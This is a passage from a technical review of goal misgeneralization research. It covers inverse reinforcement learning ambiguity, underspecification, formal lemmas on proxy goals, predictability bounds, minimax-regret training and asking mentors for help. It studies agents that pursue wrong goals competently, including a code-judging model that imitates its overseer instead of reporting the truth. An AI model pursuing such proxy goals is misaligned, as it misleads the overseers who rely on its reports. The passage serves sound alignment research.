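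Hägele and colleagues found that this share rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions tended to be less consistent, although that trend was noisy. They conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

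The measurements indicate how consistently a policy behaves, but consistency is a poor proxy for having a goal. If the coin policies score 1 for getting a moved coin and 0 for missing it, A and B both score 0 every time, so the error of each is entirely bias, although B only freezes. If another policy chooses with equal probability on each run between collecting the coin and running past it, half of its squared error is variance, yet every one of its failures is a competent run to the wall. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* makes the related argument that the technical meaning of "incoherence" differs from the ordinary one and that the presentation of the results switches between them.

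Hägele and colleagues suggest dividing bias further, into the gap between average behaviour and the training objective and the gap between that objective and what the designers intended. The second gap is reward misspecification. Goal misgeneralization and consistent incompetence would both fall in the first, so this division doesn't separate them either.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, instead estimate capabilities and propensities, or behavioural tendencies, from success on many tasks. They start from a model used in educational testing, in which the probability of success rises with ability θ and falls with difficulty b:

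P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and a sets how sharply. A propensity works differently because too much of it can be as harmful as too little. For propensities, θ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only when θ lies between a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ))

The factor A makes the highest probability equal to 1. In one example, a model has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot holds $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. Comparing many such choices shows how strong the preference is, and the questions are easy enough that lack of ability should rarely explain a mistake.

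Romero-Alvarado and colleagues shifted the propensities of six families of language models. Estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and propensities and capabilities together predicted success better than either alone. This is good evidence that the two carry different information about a system. But the researchers chose the four propensities in advance, including risk aversion and a readiness to answer beyond one's knowledge, so the method does not discover an unknown proxy goal. It also assumes that greater capability never reduces the chance of success. That assumption fails in the trap example, where an agent that got better at finding the trap would appear to have become less capable.

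## How far does behaviour in training determine the goal pursued elsewhere?

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows any behaviour to fit any goal because it puts no limit on how badly the agent plans. If an observer assumes that the agent is competent, meaning that it acts optimally for whatever goal it has, much of this ambiguity disappears. The remaining goals are those a competent agent could have picked up in training without anyone noticing.

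### Inferring a reward from optimal behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In the basic version, the observer knows the environment, sees the agent's complete policy and assumes it is optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity that remain.

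Representational ambiguity concerns only how one writes the reward down. Suppose four states are worth (1, 2, 3, 4) to an agent. Subtracting 1 from each and dividing by 3 gives (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), and an agent with these rewards behaves the same way in every environment. The subtraction removes a bonus that the agent would get wherever it went, and the division changes the units. Amin and Singh also put the reward that is the same in every state in this category. Every policy is optimal for it, so no observation can rule it out.

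Experimental ambiguity arises when goals really differ but the environment happens to hide the difference. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x and stays there. x could be the only rewarding square, or another square, y, could have a smaller reward, with the agent passing through it whenever a shortest path to x allows. Rearranging the walls can show whether y is rewarding. If x is now 11 steps away and y only 4, and the agent goes to y and stays, then y must be rewarding. The choice also gives a rough measure of y's reward. With discount factor γ, staying on a square with reward R from step n onwards has a value of Rγⁿ/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.8, and we ignore anything collected on the way, y's reward must be at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of x's.

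"Get the coin" and "run right" are experimentally ambiguous in the same way until someone moves the coin.

A theorem by Ng and Russell, who introduced the problem, describes exactly which rewards fit a policy. Write P_a for the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action a, P_π for the same table under the policy's own choices, I for the identity matrix, and R for the list of rewards. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

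(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state to an agent that follows the policy. The inequality therefore requires the policy's action to lead to states at least as valuable, on average, as those any other action would lead to. Observing the agent in another environment adds another set of these inequalities, and the candidate goals are the rewards that satisfy all of them.

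Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can choose any dynamics on a fixed set of states can eliminate experimental ambiguity. Their procedure first offers the agent a choice between staying in one state and switching to another. A single experiment can test many pairs at once, so each round halves the candidates for the most rewarding state, and a similar search finds the least rewarding. In each remaining state, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjusting the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent gives that state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. With a thousand states and a precision of 1%, the whole procedure takes fewer than 30 experiments.

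They consider such complete control unrealistic, so they also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls on a 10-by-10 grid. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best of many attempts to infer the rewards from a single maze had an error above 5 on its worst square, so behaviour in one environment can leave much about the rewards undetermined.

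The method assumes that the agent is optimal in the new mazes as well as the old ones. Policy B violates this assumption because it freezes when the coin has moved. An observer who still assumed optimality would conclude that B's goal is to stay on the square where it stopped, and more experiments would only reinforce that mistake. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relaxes the assumption by requiring only that some reward close to the true one explain the behaviour. This allows for slightly suboptimal behaviour, but hardly for a failure as large as B's.

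### What different kinds of evidence leave open

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that most earlier research aimed to reproduce good behaviour in the environments where the observer had seen it. Some ambiguity about the reward does no harm for that purpose. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out when such ambiguity does cause harm in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022).

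They treat a source of data as a function f that takes a reward function and returns what an observer would see, given unlimited data. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), the observer cannot distinguish R₁ from R₂ with any amount of that data. A use of the inferred reward, such as computing an optimal policy, is another function, g. The ambiguity is harmless for that use if g(R₁) = g(R₂) whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂).

Two ways of altering a reward come up repeatedly. Potential shaping picks a number Φ(s) for each state and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The agent gains on entering a state with a high Φ and loses on leaving it, and over a whole run the changes cancel except for an amount fixed by the starting state. Redistribution shifts reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. Some of the results are:

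| What the observer sees | What remains open about the reward |
|---|---|
| The full policy of an optimal agent that sometimes takes each of its best actions | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
| The full policy of an agent that errs at random, and less often when errors cost more | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Recorded runs of the optimal agent | Also nearly everything about states the agent never visits |
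| Noisy comparisons between all possible stretches of behaviour | Only the reward for transitions that cannot happen |

In the last case, noise in the judge's choices makes them more informative. A judge who always picks the better of two stretches reveals only their order. But if mistakes are more common when the two are close in value, how often the judge makes them also shows how far apart the stretches are.

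The row on recorded runs is closest to ordinary training. An agent trained with the coin at the end never enters a state in which the coin lies elsewhere, so its training record barely restricts how much it values such a state.

In a fixed environment, most of this ambiguity is harmless if the aim is an optimal policy, but it stops being harmless when the environment changes. For example, suppose an agent can press a button that leads, with equal chances, to a green room or a red room, after which the episode ends. Leaving the button alone is worth 1. Both rooms are worth 0 under one reward function, while under another the green room is worth 10 and the red room −10. Pressing the button has an average value of 0 under both, so an agent with either goal leaves it alone. If the button instead leads to the green room 90% of the time, pressing it is still worth 0 under the first reward function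 but 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 under the second, so only an agent with the second goal presses it.

Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever the probabilities of an action's outcomes differ between training and deployment, some redistribution of the true reward gives the action any chosen average reward in deployment while leaving its average in training unchanged. The outcome probabilities in training and in deployment each sum to 1, so if they differ, neither list is a multiple of the other. Fixing the training average and choosing the deployment average therefore gives two independent linear equations in the rewards for the outcomes, and these always have a solution.

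This strong result requires rewards that can depend on an action's outcome. If the reward depends only on the current state and the action, it can't be redistributed across outcomes. The result also concerns data from a single environment. Skalse and colleagues expect data from several environments to reduce the ambiguity, consistent with Amin and Singh's findings.

### The same problem in supervised learning

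Researchers had found a similar problem in systems that only make predictions. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They examined procedures for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records. Changing something as arbitrary as the random seed left the held-out score about the same but changed how the predictors did on stress tests, which probe particular behaviours that matter in use.

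They distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict, in which doing well in training requires relying on the wrong thing. For example, doctors sometimes mark suspicious skin lesions with ink, and the mark can carry information that the photograph of the lesion lacks. The most accurate predictor on such photographs has to use the ink. In transfer bounds, a conflict like this raises λ, because no single rule does as well as possible on both distributions. Underspecification can occur with λ at 0, as it does for the three coin policies.

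Retraining with different seeds helps to distinguish a structural conflict from underspecification. A structural conflict should produce much the same defect every time, while an underspecified procedure produces varying ones, like the shifting colour preferences that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found in their maze agents. But variation between seeds is not evidence of a wrong goal, because a procedure that returns policy A on one seed and policy B on another is underspecified, and its failures include both goal and capability misgeneralization.

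### A wrong goal that training cannot exclude

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Friedl, Ward and colleagues, expresses this ambiguity as a formal result about goal misgeneralization. It represents an agent's situation as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. Chance variables describe the environment, decision variables are the agent's choices, and utility variables measure success. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent knows that variable's value when it chooses.

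The diagram for the coin example needs only three variables: the coin's position X, the agent's decision D and the utility U. An arrow runs from X to D because the agent can see the coin, and arrows run from X and D to U because together they determine whether the agent gets the coin. A change of distribution is an intervention, written σ, that replaces the probabilities of some variables and leaves the rest of the diagram unchanged. Here σ changes the coin's position from always at the end to partway along in half the levels.

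An agent, in this framework, is a map that gives a policy for every such σ. It is robustly capable on a set of distributions, with respect to some utility, if its policy is optimal for that utility on every distribution in the set. Three definitions build on this, where S is the set of training distributions, U the training objective and Ũ another utility:

- Training is ambiguous between U and Ũ if, on every distribution in S, the two have exactly the same optimal policies.
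- Ũ diverges substantially from U if, on some distribution, every policy that is optimal for Ũ is very bad by the standard of U.
- An agent's goal misgeneralizes if the agent is robustly capable with respect to U on S, while on new distributions it is robustly capable with respect to some other Ũ and very bad by the standard of U.

Lemma 1 of the paper states that if training is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, and the training method might output any agent that is robustly capable on S, then the method might output an agent whose goal misgeneralizes.

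The proof constructs an agent that is optimal for Ũ under every possible distribution. Because training is ambiguous, this agent's policies are also optimal for U on all of S, so training might output it. Because Ũ diverges from U, there is a distribution outside S on which the agent does very badly by U while pursuing Ũ perfectly. In the coin example, this agent is policy A.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that training is indifferent between agents that are equally capable in training. Part of Friedl and colleagues' definition of indifference is that, as far as developers can tell, the method could produce either agent. A real algorithm has inductive biases and may strongly favour one agent. If developers knew that their method favoured coin-seekers, the lemma would not apply to it.

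The lemma therefore shows that goal misgeneralization is possible, but not how likely it is. It would hold even if training produced the wrong goal only once in a billion runs. How often that happens is an empirical question. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents with more than 100 different procedures and tests each in over 250 unfamiliar environments to see whether one can predict an agent's behaviour there from how it was trained.

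The lemma also helps less than it may seem to in separating wrong goals from incompetence. Policy B is also robustly capable on S, so a training method that favours neither policy might output B as easily as A. The argument that training can't rule out competent pursuit of a wrong goal therefore applies equally to a breakdown in capability.

The definition also does not separate goal misgeneralization from capability misgeneralization by itself. B perfectly pursues the contrived goal, which diverges substantially from the intended one because every policy that is optimal for it misses all the moved coins. B's failure therefore meets the literal definition of goal misgeneralization, unless one restricts which utilities count, as Shah and colleagues do.

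Friedl and colleagues are interested in honesty. Suppose developers train a model to judge whether pieces of code are correct, and a human engineer supplies the feedback. If the engineer makes no mistakes in training, the goals "report whether the code is correct" and "report what the engineer would think" have the same optimal policies in training. Those policies differ on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice. By the lemma, an indifferent training method may produce a model that imitates the engineer's judgment, even though all the feedback was right. If the engineer does make mistakes in training and the model can learn to predict them, the outcome is worse, because under some technical conditions every robustly capable model imitates the engineer. This second case is closer to reward misspecification.

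### Predicting choices instead of losses

An observer who can't determine an agent's goal may still be able to predict some of its behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much. They assume that the agent has an internal causal model of the world and chooses whatever maximizes expected utility according to that model. Richens and Everitt had already proved that sufficiently capable agents must have such a model.

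They also assume that the agent is grounded, meaning that for every decision it could make in the training environment, its model gives the correct probabilities for everything observable that would follow. Grounding is a form of competence, but only in the training environment. Models that make the same predictions there can make different predictions about a new environment.

Their running example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for a disease. The outcome Y is 1 if the patient is healthy afterwards and 0 otherwise. It also depends on blood pressure, Z, which takes the values 0 and 1, and on hidden facts about the patient. There are five equally common types of patient, and nobody can observe a patient's type:

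| Patient type | Blood pressure Z | Healthy after treatment 0 | Healthy after treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no | yes |
| 2 | 0 | no | yes |
| 3 | 0 | yes | no |
| 4 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0 | no | no |

The AI must now treat patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure, Z, to 1. Types 1 and 4 already had this blood pressure in training, so the training data cover them, but they don't show how types 2, 3 and 5 respond at the new blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues give two models that fit the training data perfectly. In one, treatment 1 now leaves 80% of patients healthy and treatment 0 only 20%, so an AI with that model chooses treatment 1. In the other, treatment 1 leaves 40% healthy and treatment 0 leaves 80%, so an AI with that model chooses treatment 0.

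To measure this uncertainty, they define the preference gap of decision d over decision d\* as the utility the agent expects from d in the new environment minus the utility it expects from d\*. The observer can't see the gap, but can calculate its lowest value across all models that fit the data. If that value is above 0, the agent must prefer d, and the observer can rule out d\*. An agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision.

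Theorem 1 gives the lowest value exactly for an intervention that sets Z to a known value z. When the agent has no other information about the case before it decides, and utility is 0 or 1, the formula reduces to

lowest gap of d over d\* = P_d(Z=z, Y=1) + P_d\*(Z=z, Y=0) − 1

where P_d stands for probabilities in the training environment under decision d. For treatment 1 over treatment 0, the terms are 0.4, since treatment 1 works for types 1 and 4, and 0.2, since treatment 0 fails for type 1. The lowest gap is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. For treatment 0 over treatment 1, it is 0.2 + 0 − 1 = −0.8. Both are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

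Counting patients gives the same figures. The 40% whose response is known give treatment 1 a lead of 20 percentage points. In the worst case for treatment 1, the other 60% would all do well on treatment 0 and badly on treatment 1, which would put treatment 1 behind by 40 points. In the best case, they would all do the reverse, and its lead would grow to 80 points.

If the treatment doesn't affect blood pressure, neither of the formula's two probabilities can exceed the share of training cases in which Z already had the new value. The lowest gap can then be positive only if that share is more than one half. In CoinRun, where the coin was never out of place in training, both probabilities are 0 and the lowest gap is −1, the lowest value possible, for every pair of decisions. Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels would raise the lowest gap to at most −0.96, although Langosco and colleagues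 found that this change made their agents much better at seeking moved coins.

Part of that pessimism comes from allowing for hidden differences. Patients with one blood pressure may differ from patients with another in ways that affect their response, so data on the first group need not apply to the second. A game designer who places coins at random knows that nothing hidden links the coin's position to the rest of the level. Bellot and colleagues show that ruling out some hidden links narrows the range of possible gaps, provided the agent's model rules them out too. Observing the agent in several environments can also narrow it.

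So far the observer has known what the AI is trying to maximize. Goal misgeneralization removes that knowledge. Suppose the AI maximizes some proxy Y\* of its own, such as its own notion of how the disease is progressing, and the observer knows only that the proxy is usually 1 when the patient is healthy:

P_d(Y\*=1 | Y=1, Z=z) ≥ α

The lowest gap of d over d\* is then at least αP_d(Z=z, Y=1) − 1. When α = 0.9, this lower bound is 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64 for treatment 1 over treatment 0, and 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82 for treatment 0 over treatment 1.

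| What the observer knows about the AI's utility | Treatment 1 over treatment 0 | Treatment 0 over treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| It is the patient's health | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| It is a proxy that is 1 for at least 90% of healthy patients | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Nothing | −1 | −1 |

Bellot and colleagues take the middle row as a sign that behaviour might remain partly predictable when the agent's goal is only roughly the intended one. The figures do improve on −1, but αP_d(Z=z, Y=1) − 1 can never rise above 0, because neither α nor the probability can exceed 1. An observer with only this assumption can therefore narrow the range of gaps but never rule out a decision. The assumption limits how often the proxy is 0 for healthy patients, but the proxy might still be 1 for all the sick ones.

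A short derivation, which is not in their paper, shows what a two-sided assumption would add. Suppose the proxy is also 1 for at most a fraction β of patients who are not healthy. The same steps then give

lowest gap of d over d\* ≥ αP_d(Z=z, Y=1) + (1 − β)P_d\*(Z=z, Y=0) − 1

With α at 0.9 and β at 0.1, the figure for treatment 1 over treatment 0 rises from −0.64 to −0.46. It can also be positive, as in a different population where 80% of patients already have the new blood pressure. If 70% of all patients are in that group and treatment 1 works for them, while 30% are in it and treatment 0 works for them, then treatment 0 fails for the other 50% in the group. The gap is at least 0.63 + 0.45 − 1 = 0.08, so the observer can be sure that the AI will not choose treatment 0 without knowing exactly what it is maximizing.

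The proxy needs to be linked to health only in the training data. Friedl and colleagues describe the assumption as correlation under the shift itself, which would be much harder to justify. The calculation doesn't use that assumption, because it already allows the proxy to take any value for patients whose response is unknown.

Knowing the goal is not enough if the change is vague. In Theorem 3, the agent learns that the mechanism behind some variable has changed, but the observer doesn't know how. The lowest gap is then −1 for every pair of decisions, whatever the agent did in training, so the observer can't rule anything out. But if the observer and the agent both know that 90% of the new patients have a blood pressure of 1, up from 40%, the lowest gap for treatment 1 over treatment 0 rises to about −0.55, while the lowest gap for treatment 0 over treatment 1 stays at −1.

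Bellot and colleagues also consider less competent agents, whose behaviour is harder to predict from their goals. If the AI's model may be off by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, −0.4 and −0.8 become −0.55 and −0.88. If the AI can tell two decisions apart only when the difference between them exceeds some threshold, the observer can rule something out only when the lowest gap exceeds that threshold, rather than just 0.

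A transfer bound limits loss and requires no assumption about any proxy. Bellot and colleagues instead bound an agent's choices, which requires knowing the agent's utility or how it relates to the intended utility. Without either, their bounds allow every choice.

Correctly predicting the choice would still not reveal its cause, as a variation on the medical example shows. Suppose that, with the second drug, treatment 1 leaves 80% of patients healthy and treatment 0 only 20%. One AI aims at health but has the mistaken model, in which treatment 0 is better. Another AI has a correct model but aims at a good reading on a blood test. The test matched health in every training patient, but under the second drug its results follow the pattern that the mistaken model predicts for health. Both AIs are grounded and behaved identically in training. Both now choose treatment 0, each with a regret of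 0.6. Better information about the drug could correct the first AI's choice but not the second's, because the second AI already has that information.

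## Can a worst-case regret guarantee do what an average-loss bound cannot?

A small average training loss offers little protection if the levels that matter are rare in training and common afterwards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore study a stricter objective, based on the levels where a policy's regret is highest.

### How rare levels disappear in an average

They first sort levels by how the two goals relate. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy in it is also optimal for the intended goal. Training in such a level never discourages an agent from pursuing the proxy. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return for the intended goal. Suppose the intended goal is for a mouse to find the cheese in a maze, and the proxy is to reach the top left corner. If walls seal off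 the corner but the mouse can still reach the cheese, the level is distinguishing, because every policy is equally good at the proxy, including one that avoids the cheese.

Three numbers, α, β and C, describe a proxy-distinguishing shift. A share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes average return over the training levels, but never perfectly in practice. Suppose, then, that it may stop at any policy whose average return is within a tolerance ε of the best. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and α ≤ ε, then by Theorem 1 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, at least one policy within the tolerance is optimal for the proxy in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best return for the intended goal.

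The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy in every level. In C-distinguishing levels it does so in a way that loses more than C, and in all other levels it does so in any optimal way. In training it loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others, so its average shortfall is at most α. In deployment it loses more than C in a share β of the levels.

Suppose α is 0.01, ε is 0.02, β is 1 and C is 0.8. The policy's shortfall is at most 0.01 in training, which is within the tolerance, and more than 0.8 in deployment. The total variation inequality can't rule this out. The two distributions are at least 0.99 apart, so when training regret is 0.01, the inequality allows a deployment regret of 1.

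Like the lemma of Friedl and colleagues, the theorem shows only that training may accept such a policy. A similar result holds for incompetence. A policy that is optimal for the intended goal in the non-distinguishing levels, but freezes and earns nothing in the others, still has a training shortfall of at most 0.01. The best return in a C-distinguishing level must exceed C, so the policy's deployment shortfall is again more than 0.8.

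### Training against the worst levels

The stricter objective is minimax expected regret. One imagines an adversary that knows the policy and picks whichever distribution of levels, Λ, gives it the most regret. The learner looks for a policy that keeps this worst case as low as possible. Theorem 2 concerns any policy that comes within ε of solving this problem, and its proof is one line:

G^R(π; T) ≤ max over Λ of G^R(π; Λ) ≤ min over π′ of max over Λ of G^R(π′; Λ) + ε = ε

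The first step holds because the adversary could have picked the deployment distribution T. The second is the definition of coming within ε. The last holds because the policy can observe which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level and has zero regret in each.

The shortfall in deployment is therefore at most 0.02 when ε is 0.02, whereas average-return training allowed a shortfall of more than 0.8. The bound has no term for the distance between the distributions. It also holds for each level separately, because the adversary can put all its weight on one level.

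A worst-case tolerance is harder to reach than an average one, though. A policy with an average regret of 0.02 can fail totally in 2% of levels, whereas a worst-case regret of 0.02 rules out total failure in any level. Much of the difficulty has moved from generalization to optimization. Anyone who wants protection against every possible shift cannot avoid this, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within ε of the best return on every distribution of levels must solve the minimax problem to within ε.

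It matters that the adversary maximizes regret rather than minimizing return. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a work on training agents against varied environments and opponents, points out that regret is low both in easy levels, where the agent succeeds, and in impossible ones, where even the best policy fails. Regret is highest in levels that are hard but solvable. An adversary that minimizes return is rewarded for picking impossible levels, which teach the agent nothing. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried such an adversary on the cheese maze, about 80% of the levels it kept were unsolvable for most training distributions, compared with about 18% of ordinary training levels. The agents did badly even in levels where the two goals agreed.

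Theorem 2 assumes that the policy sees everything relevant about the level. Suppose that in some levels a coin is behind one of two closed doors and the agent may open only one. Whatever it does, its regret is at least 0.5 in one of the two versions. In other levels the coin is visible. A policy that opens a door at random, and collects visible coins only half the time, has a worst-case regret of 0.5 and so solves the minimax problem. Yet it loses half the return if every coin in deployment is visible. The bound for partly hidden levels allows for this with an extra term, which is 0.5 here. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refined objective could remove the problem by continuing to reduce regret in other levels once the worst case can't improve.

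The guarantee also requires that the agent can train in the distinguishing levels once the adversary finds them, and that the reward is correct there. Nobody has to know the proxy or list those levels in advance. Designers are most likely to get the reward wrong in unusual situations they did not foresee. If they do, an agent that does what they wanted will have high regret under the faulty reward, and the adversary will concentrate training on the levels that teach the agent the mistake.

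### Three mazes

No existing algorithm solves the minimax problem exactly, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested approximations in three kinds of maze on a 13-by-13 grid.

| Maze | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Share of them at which ordinary training worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | reach the cheese | reach the top left corner | cheese anywhere | about 10% |
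| Cheese on a dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | cheese and dish apart | about 1% |
| Keys and chests | open chests | collect keys as well | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 and 10 | about 10% |

"Ordinary training" here is domain randomization, which samples levels from a fixed distribution. The researchers compared it with two methods of regret-based environment design, in which an adversary stores 4,096 levels with high estimated regret for the agent to practise on. Robust prioritized level replay can store only levels it samples from the training distribution. ACCEL also makes small random edits to stored levels, such as moving a wall. In the main experiments, these edits could produce variations of a distinguishing level but could not turn an ordinary level into one.

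The share of distinguishing levels in the underlying distribution ranged from 10% down to 1 in 100,000, with 0 and 100% for comparison. Both methods usually raised that share in the levels the agent practised on. In the corner maze, every regret-based method worked at 1%, where domain randomization failed. When ACCEL was given the exact best possible return for each level, it was robust in all three mazes at every share above 0. Domain randomization samples roughly 1.6 million levels in 200 million steps. At a share of 1 in 100,000, only about 16 of those would be distinguishing levels, so being able to copy them is a great advantage.

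In the dish maze, even after 1.5 billion training steps, domain randomization did worse at low shares than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

The regret-based methods also failed in several ways. Each of the less advanced methods stopped finding enough distinguishing levels when these fell below a certain share of the underlying distribution, and its agents then pursued the proxy. When the researchers tested agents on 122 versions of one maze that differed only in the cheese's position, some of the agents did not reliably get the cheese in certain positions. When the underlying distribution contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL succeeded only when its edits could move the cheese freely or change the numbers of keys and chests. Such edits don't require anyone to name the proxy, but they do require a simulator that can vary the feature that determines whether the goals conflict.

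Outside toy problems, nobody knows the best possible return in a level, so a practical method estimates regret by using the highest return the agent has ever earned there instead. If an agent has never reached the cheese in some level, its best and latest returns are both 0, so its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret may be close to 1. The estimate is least reliable for an agent that pursues the proxy every time. In the keys-and-chests maze, where chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels and agents rarely do well in them by luck, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomization.

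The maze's representation also mattered. In the dish experiments, the agent's input encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's once, to encourage a preference for the proxy. With a single encoding of each, even domain randomization was fairly robust at small shares. Theorem 1 does not address such preferences, which in practice help determine whether the failure it permits occurs.

Estimating regret is still an obstacle in work published in 2026. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) notes that computing regret is intractable for many complex tasks and that replaying sampled levels works less well as environments grow, so it uses a learned generator to build levels. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) instead chooses levels by "learnability", which favours levels the agent sometimes solves but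 has not mastered. A common learnability score is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. This score is sensible for building skill, but it could overlook a wrong goal. An agent that runs past every moved coin has a success rate of 0 in those levels, so their learnability is 0 even though its regret there is as high as possible. If the agent bumps into 10% of the coins by accident, the score rises to 0.09, out of a maximum of 0.25.

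### Both failures at once

Theorem 2 does not use the proxy, β or C. It limits regret from any cause, so it covers goal misgeneralization without requiring a definition of it. In the coin example, policies A and B both have a regret of 1 in every level with a moved coin. The adversary would pick those levels against either policy, and low worst-case regret rules out both. However, neither the objective nor the guarantee distinguishes running past a coin from freezing in front of it.

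Combining the failures in this way means that incompetence on some training levels weakens the protection against wrong goals on the others. Suppose one kind of level is so hard that the agent's regret there never falls below 0.6. The smallest tolerance it can satisfy is then 0.6, so the guarantee allows it to lose up to 0.6 on every other level by pursuing a proxy. An exact adversary would also keep choosing the hard levels and ignore distinguishing levels where the regret was only 0.5. The methods in the experiments store thousands of levels, which should reduce this effect.

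When the worst-case regret really is small, it constrains the agent's goals more than a small average loss does. The agent can't be competently pursuing any goal that would lead to regret above ε in any level, however rare that level is. Regret within a level is still an average over chance events, so the guarantee bounds the probability of rare disasters there only through Markov's inequality. The guarantee also covers only levels that the adversary could have chosen, so an agent might pursue a proxy that agrees with the intended goal throughout the simulator but diverges from it in a situation the simulator can't produce.

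Abdel Sadek and colleagues hope the approach will improve as systems become more capable, since a more capable adversary should be better at finding or constructing rare levels with high regret. This is an advantage over methods that become less safe as capability increases. But the adversary also needs an accurate estimate of what a good policy would have earned, and the keys-and-chests results show that a more flexible search with a biased estimate can do harm. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training a second policy to estimate the best return, which would help to the extent that the second policy does not share the first one's wrong goal.

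### When the new situations cannot enter training

Sometimes every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, so an adversary has no distinguishing level to find. The agent could then try to notice that a situation is unfamiliar and ask for help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They ran the usual agent, trained with the coin always at the end of the level, on 1,000 levels where the coin had been moved. At any step, the agent could let an "expert", a second agent trained with randomly placed coins, choose the move.

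The first agent asked for help whenever it was unsure of its next move, for example when the probability of its most likely move fell below a threshold. All five measures of uncertainty the researchers tried did somewhat better than no help. But the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and seldom when it met the coin. Uncertainty about moves seems better suited to detecting incompetence than a wrong goal, because an agent that is good at pursuing a proxy has little reason to be unsure.

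Trinh and colleagues next used an anomaly detector, a program that flags inputs unlike those in training. It did somewhat better on the agent's internal representation of the screen, and hardly better on the screen itself, where the coin takes up few pixels. Neither version clearly beat asking for help at random moments, which outperformed all the measures of uncertainty. Random requests probably helped because many came early, before the agent had missed the coin.

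To see how much better asking for help could work, the researchers trained two controllers on the test levels themselves to decide when to call the expert. Both did far better than every other method. The controller that received the screen image called the expert in 11.4% of steps when a coin was present and never without one. The other received only the first agent's internal representation, and it called the expert less often with a coin present (6.1%) than without one (13.4%). Its calls came mostly near ledges, where there were often coins.

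Trinh and colleagues infer from this that the first agent's network does not represent the coin at all. The evidence is indirect, since ledges may have been an easier cue for the controller to use. But if Trinh and colleagues are right, the agent may not meet Shah and colleagues' quick-tuning condition, and CoinRun would be a less pure case of a wrong goal.

*YRC-Bench* (2025), which tests methods for deciding when an agent should yield control to an expert, is more favourable to simple methods. It finds that simple signals from the agent's own output scores often suffice when the shift mainly affects how the agent behaves and not how the environment looks. Its experts are also simulated, and human experts may be less consistent.

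### Guarantees for agents that ask

An agent in deployment may be unable to recover from a mistake. Suppose one of two untested actions leads to permanent high reward and the other to permanent low reward, and the agent cannot tell which is which. Caution doesn't help, because the agent can learn only by acting. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) adds a mentor who shows the right action when asked. The payoff at each step is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding it altogether. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's.

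They also assume local generalization: what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Write μ(x, a) for the payoff of action a in situation x, and m(x) for the mentor's action there. For some constant L and any two situations x and x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the situations.

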